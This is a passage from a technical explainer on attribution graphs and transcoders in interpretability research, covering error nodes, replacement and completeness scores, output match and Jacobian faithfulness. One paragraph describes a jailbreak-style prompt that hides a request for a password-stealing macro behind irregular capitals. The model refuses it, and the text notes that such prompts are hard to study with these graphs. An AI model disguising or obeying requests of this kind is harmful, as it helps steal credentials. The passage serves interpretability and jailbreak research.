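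The method does not determine how much to prune. Ameisen and colleagues describe their thresholds as arbitrary, a manual compromise between keeping important paths and keeping the graph readable. Other papers use different thresholds. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) keeps 80 percent for nodes and 95 percent for edges. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) selects features up to 95 percent of cumulative influence, which typically reduces 600 to 5,000 features to between 200 and 700. For image generation, *DifFRACT* reuses the influence matrix on graphs that typically have a thousand nodes and around 100,000 edges before pruning, but measures influence on a chosen feature instead of an output token. Node counts from different papers are therefore comparable only if the thresholds match, and a sparse diagram may reflect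 a low threshold as much as a simple mechanism.

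## What do error nodes hide, and how much of the graph rests on them?

The local replacement model exactly matches the original model on its prompt even when the transcoder is poor, because the stored errors make up the difference. With a poor transcoder, more of the computation comes from error nodes, and the graph can be used to measure how much.

### What an error node can contain

Each error node is a single vector containing everything the features missed at one layer and token position, which may be several unrelated things. The 18-layer model of Ameisen and colleagues has 17 MLPs, so a 20-token prompt gives 340 error nodes.

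Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of the error to dictionaries (the learned sets of features) that are too small to have a feature for every concept the model might represent. If the MLP writes a vector for an obscure town and no feature stands for that town, the error node contains whatever part of the vector other features don't approximate.

An error can also come from a feature that is present but has the wrong strength. Suppose the MLP writes $a\,d$, where $d$ is a vector of length one, and the transcoder has a feature with exactly this decoder vector. With the sparsity penalty of Dunefsky and colleagues, training minimizes

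$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

over the activation $z$. The minimum is at $z = a - \lambda/2$, so the feature fires too weakly and the error node contains $(\lambda/2)\,d$. Here the error node holds more of a concept that the graph already shows. The tanh penalty used for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) reduces this effect for strongly active features, because it levels off.

A third possibility is dense structure, where an MLP may adjust a large number of directions at once, each by a small amount. A transcoder would need hundreds of active features to reproduce this, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Adding features to the transcoder would not necessarily help, because many would still have to be active together.

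Other gaps in a graph never show up as error nodes. Freezing the attention patterns leaves out why the model attended where it did, but it produces no error vector because the recorded patterns are correct. A wrong or vague feature label doesn't produce one either. Ameisen and colleagues say another major source of error is the gap between their interpretations of features and what the features represent. They say their interpretations are usually much too coarse to account for the exact activations.

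### Why tracing stops at an error node

The edges out of an error node are as exact as any others in the local replacement model. A reader can see, for example, that something at layer 6, on the fourth token, raised a certain feature's input by 3, but not what it was or what caused it.

The software traces a feature back using the feature's encoder vector, which determines how the feature responds to the stream. An error vector has no encoder, so it can't be traced back this way. It is the difference between the output of thousands of neurons and the output of the transcoder, and no single direction in the stream determines it. An analyst could differentiate through the real MLP to estimate what caused the error, but this would bring back the gradient approximations that transcoders are meant to avoid. Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere", and call the unobserved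 part of the model's mechanism "dark matter".

In one example, error nodes hide the whole explanation. The prompt asks for an office macro that steals passwords, with the key words disguised by irregular capitals and misplaced letters. The model refuses, and features related to refusal are active on the tokens that open the assistant's turn. However, almost all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes, so an analyst can't trace the refusal features back to the words that caused them or see how the model recognized the request as harmful.

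Ameisen and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the prompt is very different from typical text and the transcoder probably predicts the model's activity badly on it. The model itself evidently handled the disguised prompt. Such failures seriously limit the use of graphs to study jailbreaks, which often rely on unusual text. A low average error on ordinary text is little evidence that the error will be low on such prompts.

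Errors matter less when they lie outside the mechanism of interest. Ameisen and colleagues found interesting mechanisms in their other case studies despite the error nodes, though they call those circuits partial. Hanna and colleagues warn that graphs may miss important mechanisms when much of the flow starts at error nodes.

### The replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both use the normalized edges $A_{t,s}$, the share of target $t$'s input that comes from source $s$ after all edges are made positive. They also use $I_t$, the influence of node $t$ on the output. An output node has no influence on itself, so its weight is its probability, as in the edge-pruning procedure of Ameisen and colleagues.

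The replacement score is the embeddings' share of the influence that originates at nodes without inputs:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{s \in \text{embeddings}} I_s}{\sum_{s \in \text{embeddings}} I_s + \sum_{s \in \text{errors}} I_s}$$

Every path traced back from the output ends at a prompt token's embedding or at an error node, so $R$ is the share of paths, weighted by strength, that end at an embedding. In the five-node example, $R$ is 0.625, as found earlier.

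The completeness score looks at one step at a time. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes it as the fraction of each node's input edges that come from features or embeddings, weighted by that node's influence:

$$C = \frac{\sum_t I_t \left(1 - \sum_{s \in \text{errors}} A_{t,s}\right)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

If $t$ runs over the nodes that have inputs, the example gives:

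| Node | Weight | Share of input not from errors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Y$ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| $B$ | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| $A$ | 0.625 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Total | 2.125 | | 1.75 |

Completeness is $1.75 / 2.125$, or about 0.82. It is higher than the replacement score because $B$ still counts for three quarters of its weight when a quarter of its input comes from an error node.

The definition in words doesn't specify how to score nodes without inputs. A program that computes one minus the error share for every row of the matrix gives such nodes a value of 1, as if they were fully explained. If $E$ and the error node are included in this way, the totals become 2.75 and 3.125, and completeness rises to 0.88, with part of the increase coming from the error node itself. Completeness scores from different programs are comparable only if the programs treat these nodes the same way.

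Direct paths from an embedding to the output, through attention alone, count as explained in both scores, so even a transcoder with no active features can score above zero.

### Why the two scores differ

Ameisen and colleagues report both scores for one of their example prompts, which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". They compare a CLT with per-layer transcoders, both with 10 million features in total:

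| Dictionary | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Per-layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |

Completeness barely separates the two types, while replacement differs by 0.24. The reason is path length. Imagine walking backward from the output, choosing each incoming edge with a probability equal to its normalized weight, until the walk reaches an embedding or an error. The replacement score is the probability of ending at an embedding. A node's weight is the probability that the walk visits it, so the weights of all the nodes with inputs add up to the average number of steps, $L$. One minus completeness is the average chance, per step, of stepping into an error. Since the walk ends at the first error it meets,

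$$1 - R = L\,(1 - C)$$

In the five-node example, $L$ is 2.125, and $2.125 \times 0.176 = 0.375$, as it should be.

For the "telephone" prompt, this equation gives an average of about 1.95 steps with the CLT and 2.9 with per-layer transcoders. The chance of hitting an error at each step is nearly the same, 20 percent with the CLT and 22 percent with per-layer transcoders, but the per-layer paths are about one step longer on average. If they were as short as the CLT's, the per-layer replacement score would be $1 - 1.95 \times 0.22$, or about 0.57. So 0.04 of the 0.24 difference in replacement score comes from the higher chance of an error at each step, and the other 0.20 comes from longer paths.

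These figures depend on the assumption that only nodes with inputs count toward completeness. If all nodes counted, the CLT's average path would be about 0.95 steps, which is impossible because every path has at least one step. Rounding could bring the average just above one, but then almost no paths would pass through intermediate features. The published scores therefore probably count only nodes with inputs.

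Longer chains are also more fragile. In the per-layer graph for a prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. If a fifth of the input at each step came from errors, only $0.8^7$, or 21 percent, of the chain's strength would lead back to its start. If the transcoder at one layer has no Copenhagen feature, the chain breaks there. Ameisen and colleagues call this chain-breaking and list protection against it as one advantage of CLTs. On this prompt, the CLT collapsed the whole chain into features at layer 1.

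A higher replacement score can therefore come from a shorter diagram as well as from better features. If the model amplifies the signal over seven layers, the CLT gets its higher score partly by leaving out steps that the model takes. Completeness, by contrast, can rise when the diagram gets longer. Inserting a node between $E$ and $A$ that only passes the signal on leaves replacement at 0.625 but raises completeness from 0.82 to 0.86, because the new node has no error in its input.

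Ameisen and colleagues found that their scores, averaged over their test prompts, improved most when they switched from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders. Adding features also helped, with diminishing returns. They use the scores to track progress in training and to flag prompts that the method handles badly, rather than optimizing them for their own sake.

*CLT-Forge* reports replacement of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for its CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both figures are well above 0.61 and 0.80, but they come from different models and prompts. By the equation above, they imply paths of about four steps, twice as long as in the "telephone" graph. With such round figures, it is hard to tell whether the paths are really longer or the library includes nodes without inputs, in which case the average is about three steps.

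### What happens when the errors are removed

The scores use the graph to estimate how much depends on errors. Researchers can also test this by removing the errors and running the model, as Marks and colleagues did with their sparse feature circuits. These circuits have error nodes for the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely damaged the model's performance and limited how well even large circuits could do. Removing only the attention and MLP error nodes did less harm.

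This difference makes sense given where the errors occur. The residual stream carries the outputs of all earlier layers, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that replaces it without an error term discards part of everything the model has computed so far, whereas an MLP output is only one layer's addition. Transcoder graphs have errors only at MLP outputs and leave the stream in place, so they are closer to the milder case. However, a full replacement model omits the error terms at every layer in the same run, and the losses can build up. Shi and colleagues list accumulated replacement error, along with dark matter, among the documented failures of methods for recovering features.

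The damage shows that the errors contain information the model uses. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the SAE's error vector and more than 90 percent of its norm (its length). Features missing from the dictionary would produce such a predictable part, because the activation contains them as linear terms. The part a linear function can't predict seemed to contain fewer unlearned features, and SAEs trained on it did worse.

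They also found that larger SAEs mostly have high error on the same passages as smaller ones. If this holds for transcoders, a bigger dictionary would generally shrink the error nodes, but the prompts with the most error would still be among the worst. It may not hold, because a transcoder approximates a computation instead of reconstructing an activation as an SAE does, and its errors may have a different structure.

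### Keeping, removing or counting errors

Analysts can keep the errors fixed, remove them, or leave them in place and count their influence as unexplained, depending on which question they want to answer.

Keeping error nodes fixed preserves the original output and lets the analyst study the features in their normal context. During an intervention, however, the errors keep values that are correct only for the unchanged run. In the five-node example, setting $E$ to zero lowers the output from 4 to 1.5 because the error node still contributes its original amount. If the error were really a missed feature that depends entirely on $E$, the original model's output would fall to 0. Fixed errors can therefore make the output look less dependent on the prompt than it is.

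Removing the errors tests whether the features alone suffice. In the example, setting the error node to zero lowers $B$ to 3 and the output to 2.5. This is 0.625 of the original output, which equals the replacement score. The two values can differ if $B$ has a threshold. If $B$ needed an input of at least 3.5 to fire, removing the error would switch it off, and the output would fall to 1. The replacement score would still be 0.625 because it is computed from the intact graph.

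The replacement score can also understate how much of the output the features reproduce. Suppose the original example had two more error nodes, with edges of +3 and −3 into $Y$. They cancel, so the output is still 4, and removing all the errors still leaves 2.5. But the replacement score drops to 0.25 because the normalization uses absolute values. The features reproduce as much of the output as before, though the lower score does reflect the two strong opposing contributions that the graph now leaves unexplained.

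Counting errors as unexplained requires no extra run of the model, and the analyst can also count anything else left out of the graph, such as pruned nodes, as unexplained. In the original five-node example, the replacement score then stays at 0.625 after the analyst prunes the error node, instead of rising to 1. If the analyst also prunes $B$, only the path from $E$ through $A$ directly to $Y$ remains explained, and the score falls to 0.25.

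The web platform Neuronpedia applies a stricter version to hand-made diagrams. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* defines the scores so that only features the analyst has grouped count as explained. A low score may therefore mean that the transcoder has large errors or that the analyst has grouped few features. Comparing the simplified diagram's score with that of the full, unpruned graph helps distinguish these cases, which call for different remedies.

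Scores on unpruned graphs depend on the dictionary, but a dictionary with lower reconstruction error doesn't always score higher. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* compares three kinds of SAE on 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. A nested model had a slightly larger per-token error than a standard per-token SAE (0.167 against 0.162) but the highest replacement and completeness scores at every conversation length.

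## How closely do surrogate features reproduce activations and outputs?

The replacement and completeness scores describe the graph for a single prompt, with the errors left in place. Researchers also evaluate a dictionary over a large body of text. Reconstruction error measures how far the features' reconstruction of each MLP's output is from the true output. Output match compares the model's next-token predictions before and after transcoders replace all the MLPs, with no error correction. Both tend to improve as dictionaries grow, but a surrogate that does well on one measure can do badly on the other.

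The names are easy to confuse. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) uses "replacement" for output match but groups a graph's replacement score with reconstruction. This grouping makes sense because the replacement score depends on how large the errors are while they are still in place, whereas output match depends on what happens when they are removed.

### Reconstruction error and the number of active features

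The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). For an MLP output $y$ with reconstruction $\hat{y}$ and average $\bar{y}$,

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \bar{y} \rVert^2}$$

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction. An FVU of 1 is no better than always predicting the average output, and worse surrogates can exceed 1. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the FVU of one published transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B depended heavily on the activation function, which its release doesn't name. With the same weights, the FVU was 0.15 using TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest activations, and 0.99 using ReLU.

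The error also looks smaller if a paper divides by the average squared length of $y$ instead of its variance. When the mean $\bar{y}$ accounts for half of that squared length, an FVU of 0.2 becomes 0.1.

Reconstruction error trades off against L0, the average number of features active at a token. Without a sparsity penalty, a wide transcoder could imitate the MLP very closely by using thousands of features at once, but nobody could read the resulting graph. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because early trials suggested that this gave interpretable graphs. They report these values for their largest CLTs, with the error averaged across layers:

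| Model | Features | Training tokens | L0 | Normalized error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | about 3 billion | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | about 16 billion | 235 | 21.7% |

The Haiku dictionary leaves nearly twice as much unexplained as the 18-layer model's, even though it has three times as many features and activates 2.7 times as many per token. A likely reason is that Haiku, the more capable model, represents more concepts than 30 million features can cover. Larger dictionaries reduced the error in both models. L0 stayed roughly constant in the 18-layer model and fell in Haiku, where it would have risen if the researchers hadn't increased the sparsity penalty along with the dictionary size.

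L0 values from different papers may cover different numbers of layers. The figure of 88 appears to cover all layers, since these graphs have about a hundred active features per token. Shabalin and Piotrowski list an L0 of 47 for a per-layer transcoder at one layer of Gemma 3 4B. If the model's other 33 layers are similar, the total is about 1,600 active features per token.

A low average error suggests that, on text like the training data, the active features account for most of what the MLPs write, but a single layer can still have a high error. An average of 11.5 percent over 17 MLPs could come from 16 layers at 8 percent and one at 68 percent, and any chain of features that passes through that last layer would probably break there.

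### Output match

Researchers measure output match in two ways. Top-token agreement is the fraction of cases in which both models give the highest probability to the same next token. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. If $P$ is the original model's distribution over the vocabulary and $Q$ is the replacement model's, it is

$$D_{KL}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

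which is zero only if the two are identical.

Top-token agreement and KL divergence can give conflicting results on a single token. If the original model gives two candidates probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the replacement model gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the top token changes but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. If the original instead gives 0.95 and 0.05 and the replacement gives 0.55 and 0.45, the top token stays the same but the KL divergence is 0.41.

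The 10-million-feature CLT for the 18-layer model reconstructs MLP outputs with 11.5 percent error, but in the test by Ameisen and colleagues it matched the original model's top token on 50 percent of a varied sample of text. Agreement rose with dictionary size and was higher for CLTs than for per-layer transcoders.

The 50 percent figure covers only tokens that the original model predicts correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. This limit excludes tokens that Ameisen and colleagues call "boring", such as the obvious end of a word. Excluding them probably lowers the figure, because the original model's first choice is so far ahead of its second on those tokens that even a poor replacement model would usually match it. For example, if 60 percent of all tokens were above the limit and the replacement model matched 95 percent of them, agreement on the whole text would be $0.6 \times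 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5$, or 77 percent.

The other condition, that the original model be correct, probably raises agreement instead, because it removes many tokens on which the model had no clear top prediction and a small disturbance could change the top token. On the tokens that remain, the original's top token is always the true next token, so the replacement model's 50 percent agreement is also its accuracy. A separately trained language model would also get many of these tokens right without imitating the original, so some of the 50 percent may reflect how predictable the text is.

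### Why errors compound

Researchers train transcoders only on the original model's activations, but in the full replacement model each one reads a stream that earlier substitutions have distorted. If $x$ is the original stream and $\delta$ the distortion, the difference between a per-layer transcoder's output and the original MLP's output has two parts:

$$TC(x+\delta) - \text{MLP}(x) = \big[TC(x) - \text{MLP}(x)\big] + \big[TC(x+\delta) - TC(x)\big]$$

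Reconstruction error measures only the first part. The second part depends on how the transcoder responds to streams that the original model doesn't produce, and training doesn't control this. For example, a small distortion can push a feature's input below its threshold, so the feature writes nothing. The full replacement model also computes its attention patterns afresh, so a distorted stream changes where the heads attend.

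The total error grows faster if the errors from different layers point the same way or if later layers amplify them. Suppose each of 17 layers adds an error of length 1. If the errors point in unrelated directions and the layers just pass them on, the total length is about $\sqrt{17}$, or 4.1. If they all point the same way, it is 17. If each layer also amplifies the existing error by 10 percent, it is about 40. The reconstruction error at each layer, measured on the original stream, could be the same in all three cases.

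### Better predictions from a worse reconstruction

Surrogate features with low reconstruction error can still match the model's outputs poorly, because errors compound across layers. The match can also be good despite a high error, because reconstruction error weights each direction by its variance, whether or not later layers use it.

A surrogate's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) doesn't measure how well it preserves the model's prediction. For example, an MLP output might vary along two directions, with 90 percent of the variance in the first, while only the second affects the next token. A surrogate that reproduced only the first direction would have an FVU of 0.1, even though it would lose everything relevant to the prediction. Reproducing only the second would leave the prediction intact but give an FVU of 0.9.

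Shabalin and Piotrowski found a milder version of this in real models. They used the MLP's own neurons instead of training new features, and set all but the $k$ most active to zero at each token, with $k$ between 32 and 128. Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons per layer. They counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units because the two tend to respond to different inputs.

Without further changes, the pruned neurons did badly on both measures, consistent with Ameisen and colleagues' earlier finding that transcoders beat raw neurons. On Gemma 3 4B, the FVU was above 1. Shabalin and Piotrowski think the likely cause is that this model normalizes each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. The same normalization leads to higher KL divergence for Gemma 3 transcoders than for Llama and Qwen transcoders at similar L0, so KL values from different models aren't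 directly comparable.

They then trained a linear correction for each layer:

$$\hat{y} = W_{recon}\, y_{k} + b$$

Here $y_k$ is the output of the pruned MLP. The correction is the same for every token, so it amounts to adjusting the vector that each neuron writes. It lowered the pruned MLP's KL divergence on Gemma 3 4B below that of transcoders, but the FVU remained substantially higher. The pruned MLP also had lower KL divergence than transcoders in the other models tested.

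Shabalin and Piotrowski next added a skip connection, a linear map from the MLP's input straight to its output, and a correction specific to each neuron. These additions lowered the FVU but not the KL divergence. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture has no bearing on the model's behavior. It is less clear how much the additions help reconstruction. According to the main text, they close some of the gap with transcoders, but in the appendix transcoders fall between the versions with and without a skip connection, which would mean that adding one closes the gap completely.

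The comparison also favors the neurons because the researchers trained the corrections partly to reduce KL divergence, on text from FineWeb, the same web dataset they used for evaluation. A transcoder trained only to match MLP outputs lacks this advantage. Each correction in Gemma 3 4B is also a 2,560 by 2,560 matrix, with about 6.6 million learned weights per layer, so the corrected surrogate no longer consists only of the model's own neurons. The experiment shows that reconstruction and output match can rank two surrogates differently, but not that neurons would still do better if transcoders received the same extra training.

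Training on KL divergence also makes a low KL weaker evidence that individual layers match the original model. One layer's correction can learn to compensate for another's error, giving the right prediction through intermediate states that the original model never had. Ameisen and colleagues hope to reduce this risk by training their CLTs to match every layer's MLP output instead of only the final prediction. A close match in predictions shows that the surrogate can reproduce the original model's predictions on similar text, but not that it follows the same steps.

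Structure that doesn't affect the average prediction may still help a reader. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and looked for units that respond to each one. For 75.6 percent of the phrases, the selected transcoder feature fired on the phrase in the passage that activated the feature most strongly, compared with almost none for neurons. They are unsure how far the original model itself represents such features.

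### Low error with the wrong features

In most language models, nobody knows the correct features, so researchers can't check whether a transcoder has found them. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small model in which they can. It has five layers and writes simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but a TopK step allows only eight to be active at a time:

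$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{out}\,\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(V_{in}\,x)\big)$$

The output is a sum of eight known value vectors, the columns of $V_{out}$ for the active neurons. The rows of $V_{in}$, called keys, determine which neurons are active. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Given a description of a neuron, a language model correctly judged whether the neuron would fire on a passage 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for neurons in an ordinary model with a similar language-modeling loss.

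The researchers trained a transcoder on the middle layer, with the same number of features as the MLP has neurons and the same limit of eight active at a time. The transcoder could in principle copy the MLP exactly. They compared its decoder vectors $r_j$ with the true value vectors $v_i$ by finding the closest match for each neuron and averaging over all $N$ neurons:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(v_i, r_j)$$

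The transcoder scored 0.709, where a perfect copy would score 1 and a set of 8,192 random directions in this model's 256-dimensional stream would score about 0.24. Its normalized reconstruction error was only 0.01. For the true keys, the score was 0.564. Edges between features depend on both encoder and decoder vectors, so both kinds of mismatch would affect a graph built from these features.

Suppose two neurons have perpendicular value vectors of equal length, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and always fire together at the same strength. A transcoder can represent both with one feature that writes $v_1 + v_2$. The reconstruction error is zero, but the feature's output vector has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, with each neuron's value vector.

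Another possible explanation is that rare neurons contribute little to the reconstruction error but count as much as common ones in the average cosine. A transcoder that recovered 62 percent of the value vectors perfectly and the rest no better than chance would also score about 0.71. The average alone doesn't show whether many features are slightly wrong or a smaller number are missing.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison with other settings and with SAEs trained on the MLP's output. These are averages over three training runs:

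| Surrogate | Active features | Error | Cosine with true value vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 4 | 0.024 | 0.661 |
| Transcoder | 8 | 0.009 | 0.709 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 0.007 | 0.720 |
| Nested transcoder | 8 | 0.036 | 0.559 |
| SAE | 8 | 0.036 | 0.464 |
| SAE | 16 | 0.025 | 0.469 |

The nested transcoder, which learns several dictionary sizes at once, has about the same error as the SAE with eight active features but recovers the value vectors better. Likewise, the transcoder with four active features has about the same error as the SAE with 16 but recovers the vectors better. The type of surrogate therefore affects recovery even when the error is similar. Among the ordinary transcoders, going from eight to 16 active features cuts the error by more than a quarter but raises the cosine by only 0.011.

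The researchers also trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer. Its error was 0.078, lower than that of either of Anthropic's CLTs, though the layer it imitated was much simpler. Its neurons had little in common with the original ones. Each drew 80 percent of its activity from about 150 original neurons, and one mixed words for body parts with expressions of time. Despite the low error, almost none of the MLP's neurons corresponded to steps in the original computation.

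A five-layer model trained on children's stories may not represent larger models, where an MLP has no enforced limit on how many neurons are active. But it is a counterexample to the idea that low reconstruction error guarantees the right features. The test also favored the transcoder, which had the right dictionary size and number of active features. Researchers don't know these values in ordinary models.

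### Vision and image generation

Surrogates for image models have mostly been tested one layer at a time. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders for CLIP and DINO, two families of image encoders, to study how these models recognize abstract concepts, such as anger, from concrete cues, such as fire. Their transcoders keep 1,024 features active, far more than the language-model dictionaries above.

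Ding and colleagues describe transcoder features as a drop-in approximation of the model's computation. Their training loss is the squared error at a single MLP, so a low loss can't establish that the encoder still works when all its MLPs are replaced at once. An end-to-end test would compare the labels the encoder assigns to images before and after replacing all the MLPs. The researchers also trained the transcoders on photographs from ImageNet but traced circuits for icons, and a low error on photographs would not guarantee a low error on simple drawings.

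Mazur and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs in the image generator FLUX.1, at an early, a middle and a late block, in the separate streams that process text and images. In all six cases, transcoders had a similar or slightly lower error at the same L0. The generator runs the same MLPs at every denoising step, but their inputs change as the noise disappears, so each transcoder is also given the current step. Without it, the transcoders for the text stream had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

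When Mazur and colleagues change a feature and generate a picture, they replace only the MLP that contains the feature with its transcoder and run the rest of the model unchanged. This prevents errors from building up across transcoders, but a good picture is then not evidence that the transcoders could replace all the MLPs together. Full replacement would be a harder test here than in a language model predicting one token, because the distorted output of each denoising step would become the input to the next, so errors could compound over steps as well as layers.

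## Do surrogate features respond to small changes as the original layer does?

An edge in an attribution graph describes how one node depends on another, but reconstruction error and output match only compare values. A transcoder can output the right vector and still depend on its input in the wrong way. To test for this, researchers compare how the transcoder and the MLP respond to a small change in the same input. On Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the responses agree only weakly, and that almost all of the agreement comes from features that closely copy single neurons.

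### Three different Jacobians

A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. For a function that turns several numbers into several others, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes when input $j$ changes and the other inputs stay still. For example, the function that turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_1 x_2,\; 3x_2)$ has this Jacobian at the point $(2, 5)$:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

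Raising $x_1$ by 0.01 raises the first output by 0.05 and leaves the second alone. At another point the entries would be different.

Three Jacobians matter for attribution graphs, and they are easy to mix up:

| Jacobian | Input and output | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen-path | the residual stream at two points in the model | attention patterns, normalization factors, MLP outputs |
| The MLP's own | one MLP's input and its output, at one token | nothing |
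| The full model's | the residual stream at one point, and a later point or the logits | nothing |

The software computes edges with the frozen-path Jacobian. A faithful transcoder's Jacobian should match the MLP's own. The full model's Jacobian describes the effect of a small change to the residual stream when everything downstream can respond to it.

The frozen-path and full Jacobians differ even where no MLP is involved. Suppose an attention head copies a value of 4 with a weight of 0.5, so it writes 2. A small change to the stream raises the value by 0.1 and the attention weight by 0.02. With the weight frozen, the output rises by $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$. In the full model, the change in weight adds another $4 \times 0.02 = 0.08$, so the output rises by about 0.13. Freezing normalization also causes a difference. Making the stream 10 percent longer has no effect on a layer that first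 divides the stream by its length, but the frozen-path Jacobian keeps the old divisor and gives a 10 percent increase.

### Exact edges with the wrong derivatives

The MLP's own Jacobian appears nowhere in the edge formula, so the edges into a feature add up correctly whatever the MLP's derivatives are. In the local replacement model, each layer computes $TC(x) + e$, with the stored error $e$ as a constant. The derivative of a constant is zero, so this layer responds to small changes with the transcoder's Jacobian, $J_{TC}$. The gap between that and the true response is the Jacobian of the error itself:

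$$J_{MLP}(x) - J_{TC}(x) = \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[\text{MLP}(x) - TC(x)\big]$$

Giving error nodes no incoming edges amounts to assuming that this difference is zero. A low reconstruction error doesn't justify the assumption, because a small error can still change quickly. For example, an error of $0.01 \sin(1000x)$ never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10.

### A transcoder that memorizes a data point

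Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a case in which a transcoder gets the outputs right and the dependence wrong. The original layer takes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input, which it can do with two ReLU neurons per coordinate:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the training data, each coordinate is a random number between −1 and 1 with a fixed probability, and is zero otherwise. A transcoder trained on this data with a tanh sparsity penalty learned almost exactly the two features per coordinate that the original layer uses.

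Olah then replaced a fraction of the data with copies of one point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. When these copies made up 5 percent of the data, the transcoder learned a new feature that detects $p$ and writes $p$:

$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\gamma\, p \cdot x - b)$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how steeply the feature responds and $b$ sets its threshold. The transcoder still had features for the three coordinates, but their encoders had rotated so that these features stayed off at $p$. The original layer has no counterpart to the new feature, since it treats $p$ like any other input.

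The sparsity penalty explains why the feature appears. Reproducing $p$ takes three active features without this feature and only one with it. The tanh penalty adds roughly $\lambda$ to the loss for each strongly active feature, so memorizing $p$ lowers the loss by about $2\lambda$ whenever $p$ occurs. If $p$ makes up a fraction $r$ of the data, the average reduction is $2\lambda r$. This agrees with Olah's experiments varying both settings, which found that memorization depends on the product of repetition and sparsity pressure, so neither alone is enough to cause it.

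Memorizing $p$ also barely reduces accuracy on other inputs. With $\gamma = 1$ and $b = 2$, for instance, the feature fires only if the first three coordinates add up to more than 2. When all three are random numbers between −1 and 1, the probability of this is 1/48, and it can't happen if any of them is zero. The problem would therefore barely affect the average reconstruction error.

In a language model's training text, $p$ could correspond to a passage copied across many websites. Olah notes that models very likely memorize some passages themselves, in which case a transcoder feature for the passage is correct. Finding such a feature therefore doesn't show whether the model memorized the passage or only the transcoder did.

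### The response at the repeated point

With the same $\gamma = 1$ and $b = 2$, the memorizing feature writes exactly the right output at $p$. Small changes to the first three coordinates expose the difference:

| Input | Original layer | Memorizing feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) |

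An attribution graph for $p$ would show edges from all three inputs to one feature and from that feature to all three outputs. A reader would wrongly conclude that the second output depends on the first input, when each output of the original layer depends only on the input at the same coordinate.

The Jacobians at $p$, restricted to these three coordinates, are

$$J_{true} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{mem} = \gamma \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

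To compare two such matrices with one number, researchers treat each as a long list of entries and take the cosine between the lists. This is the Frobenius cosine, named after the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries:

$$\cos(J, K) = \frac{\sum_{ij} J_{ij} K_{ij}}{\lVert J \rVert_F\, \lVert K \rVert_F} = \frac{3\gamma}{\sqrt{3} \times 3\gamma} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.58$$

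The factor $\gamma$ cancels, so the cosine compares the pattern of responses and ignores their overall size. The best rescaling of $K$ accounts for a fraction $\cos^2$ of the sum of squared entries in $J$. Here that fraction is one third, so even the best-scaled memorizing feature would miss two thirds of the layer's mean squared response to small nudges in random directions.

Olah argues that transcoders can diverge from the model only to a limited extent, because each one has to predict the true output after a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to hold the same memory contents after every operation would probably be the same program. However, the absolute-value example shows that the computation can differ even within one step.

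### Training a transcoder to match the Jacobian

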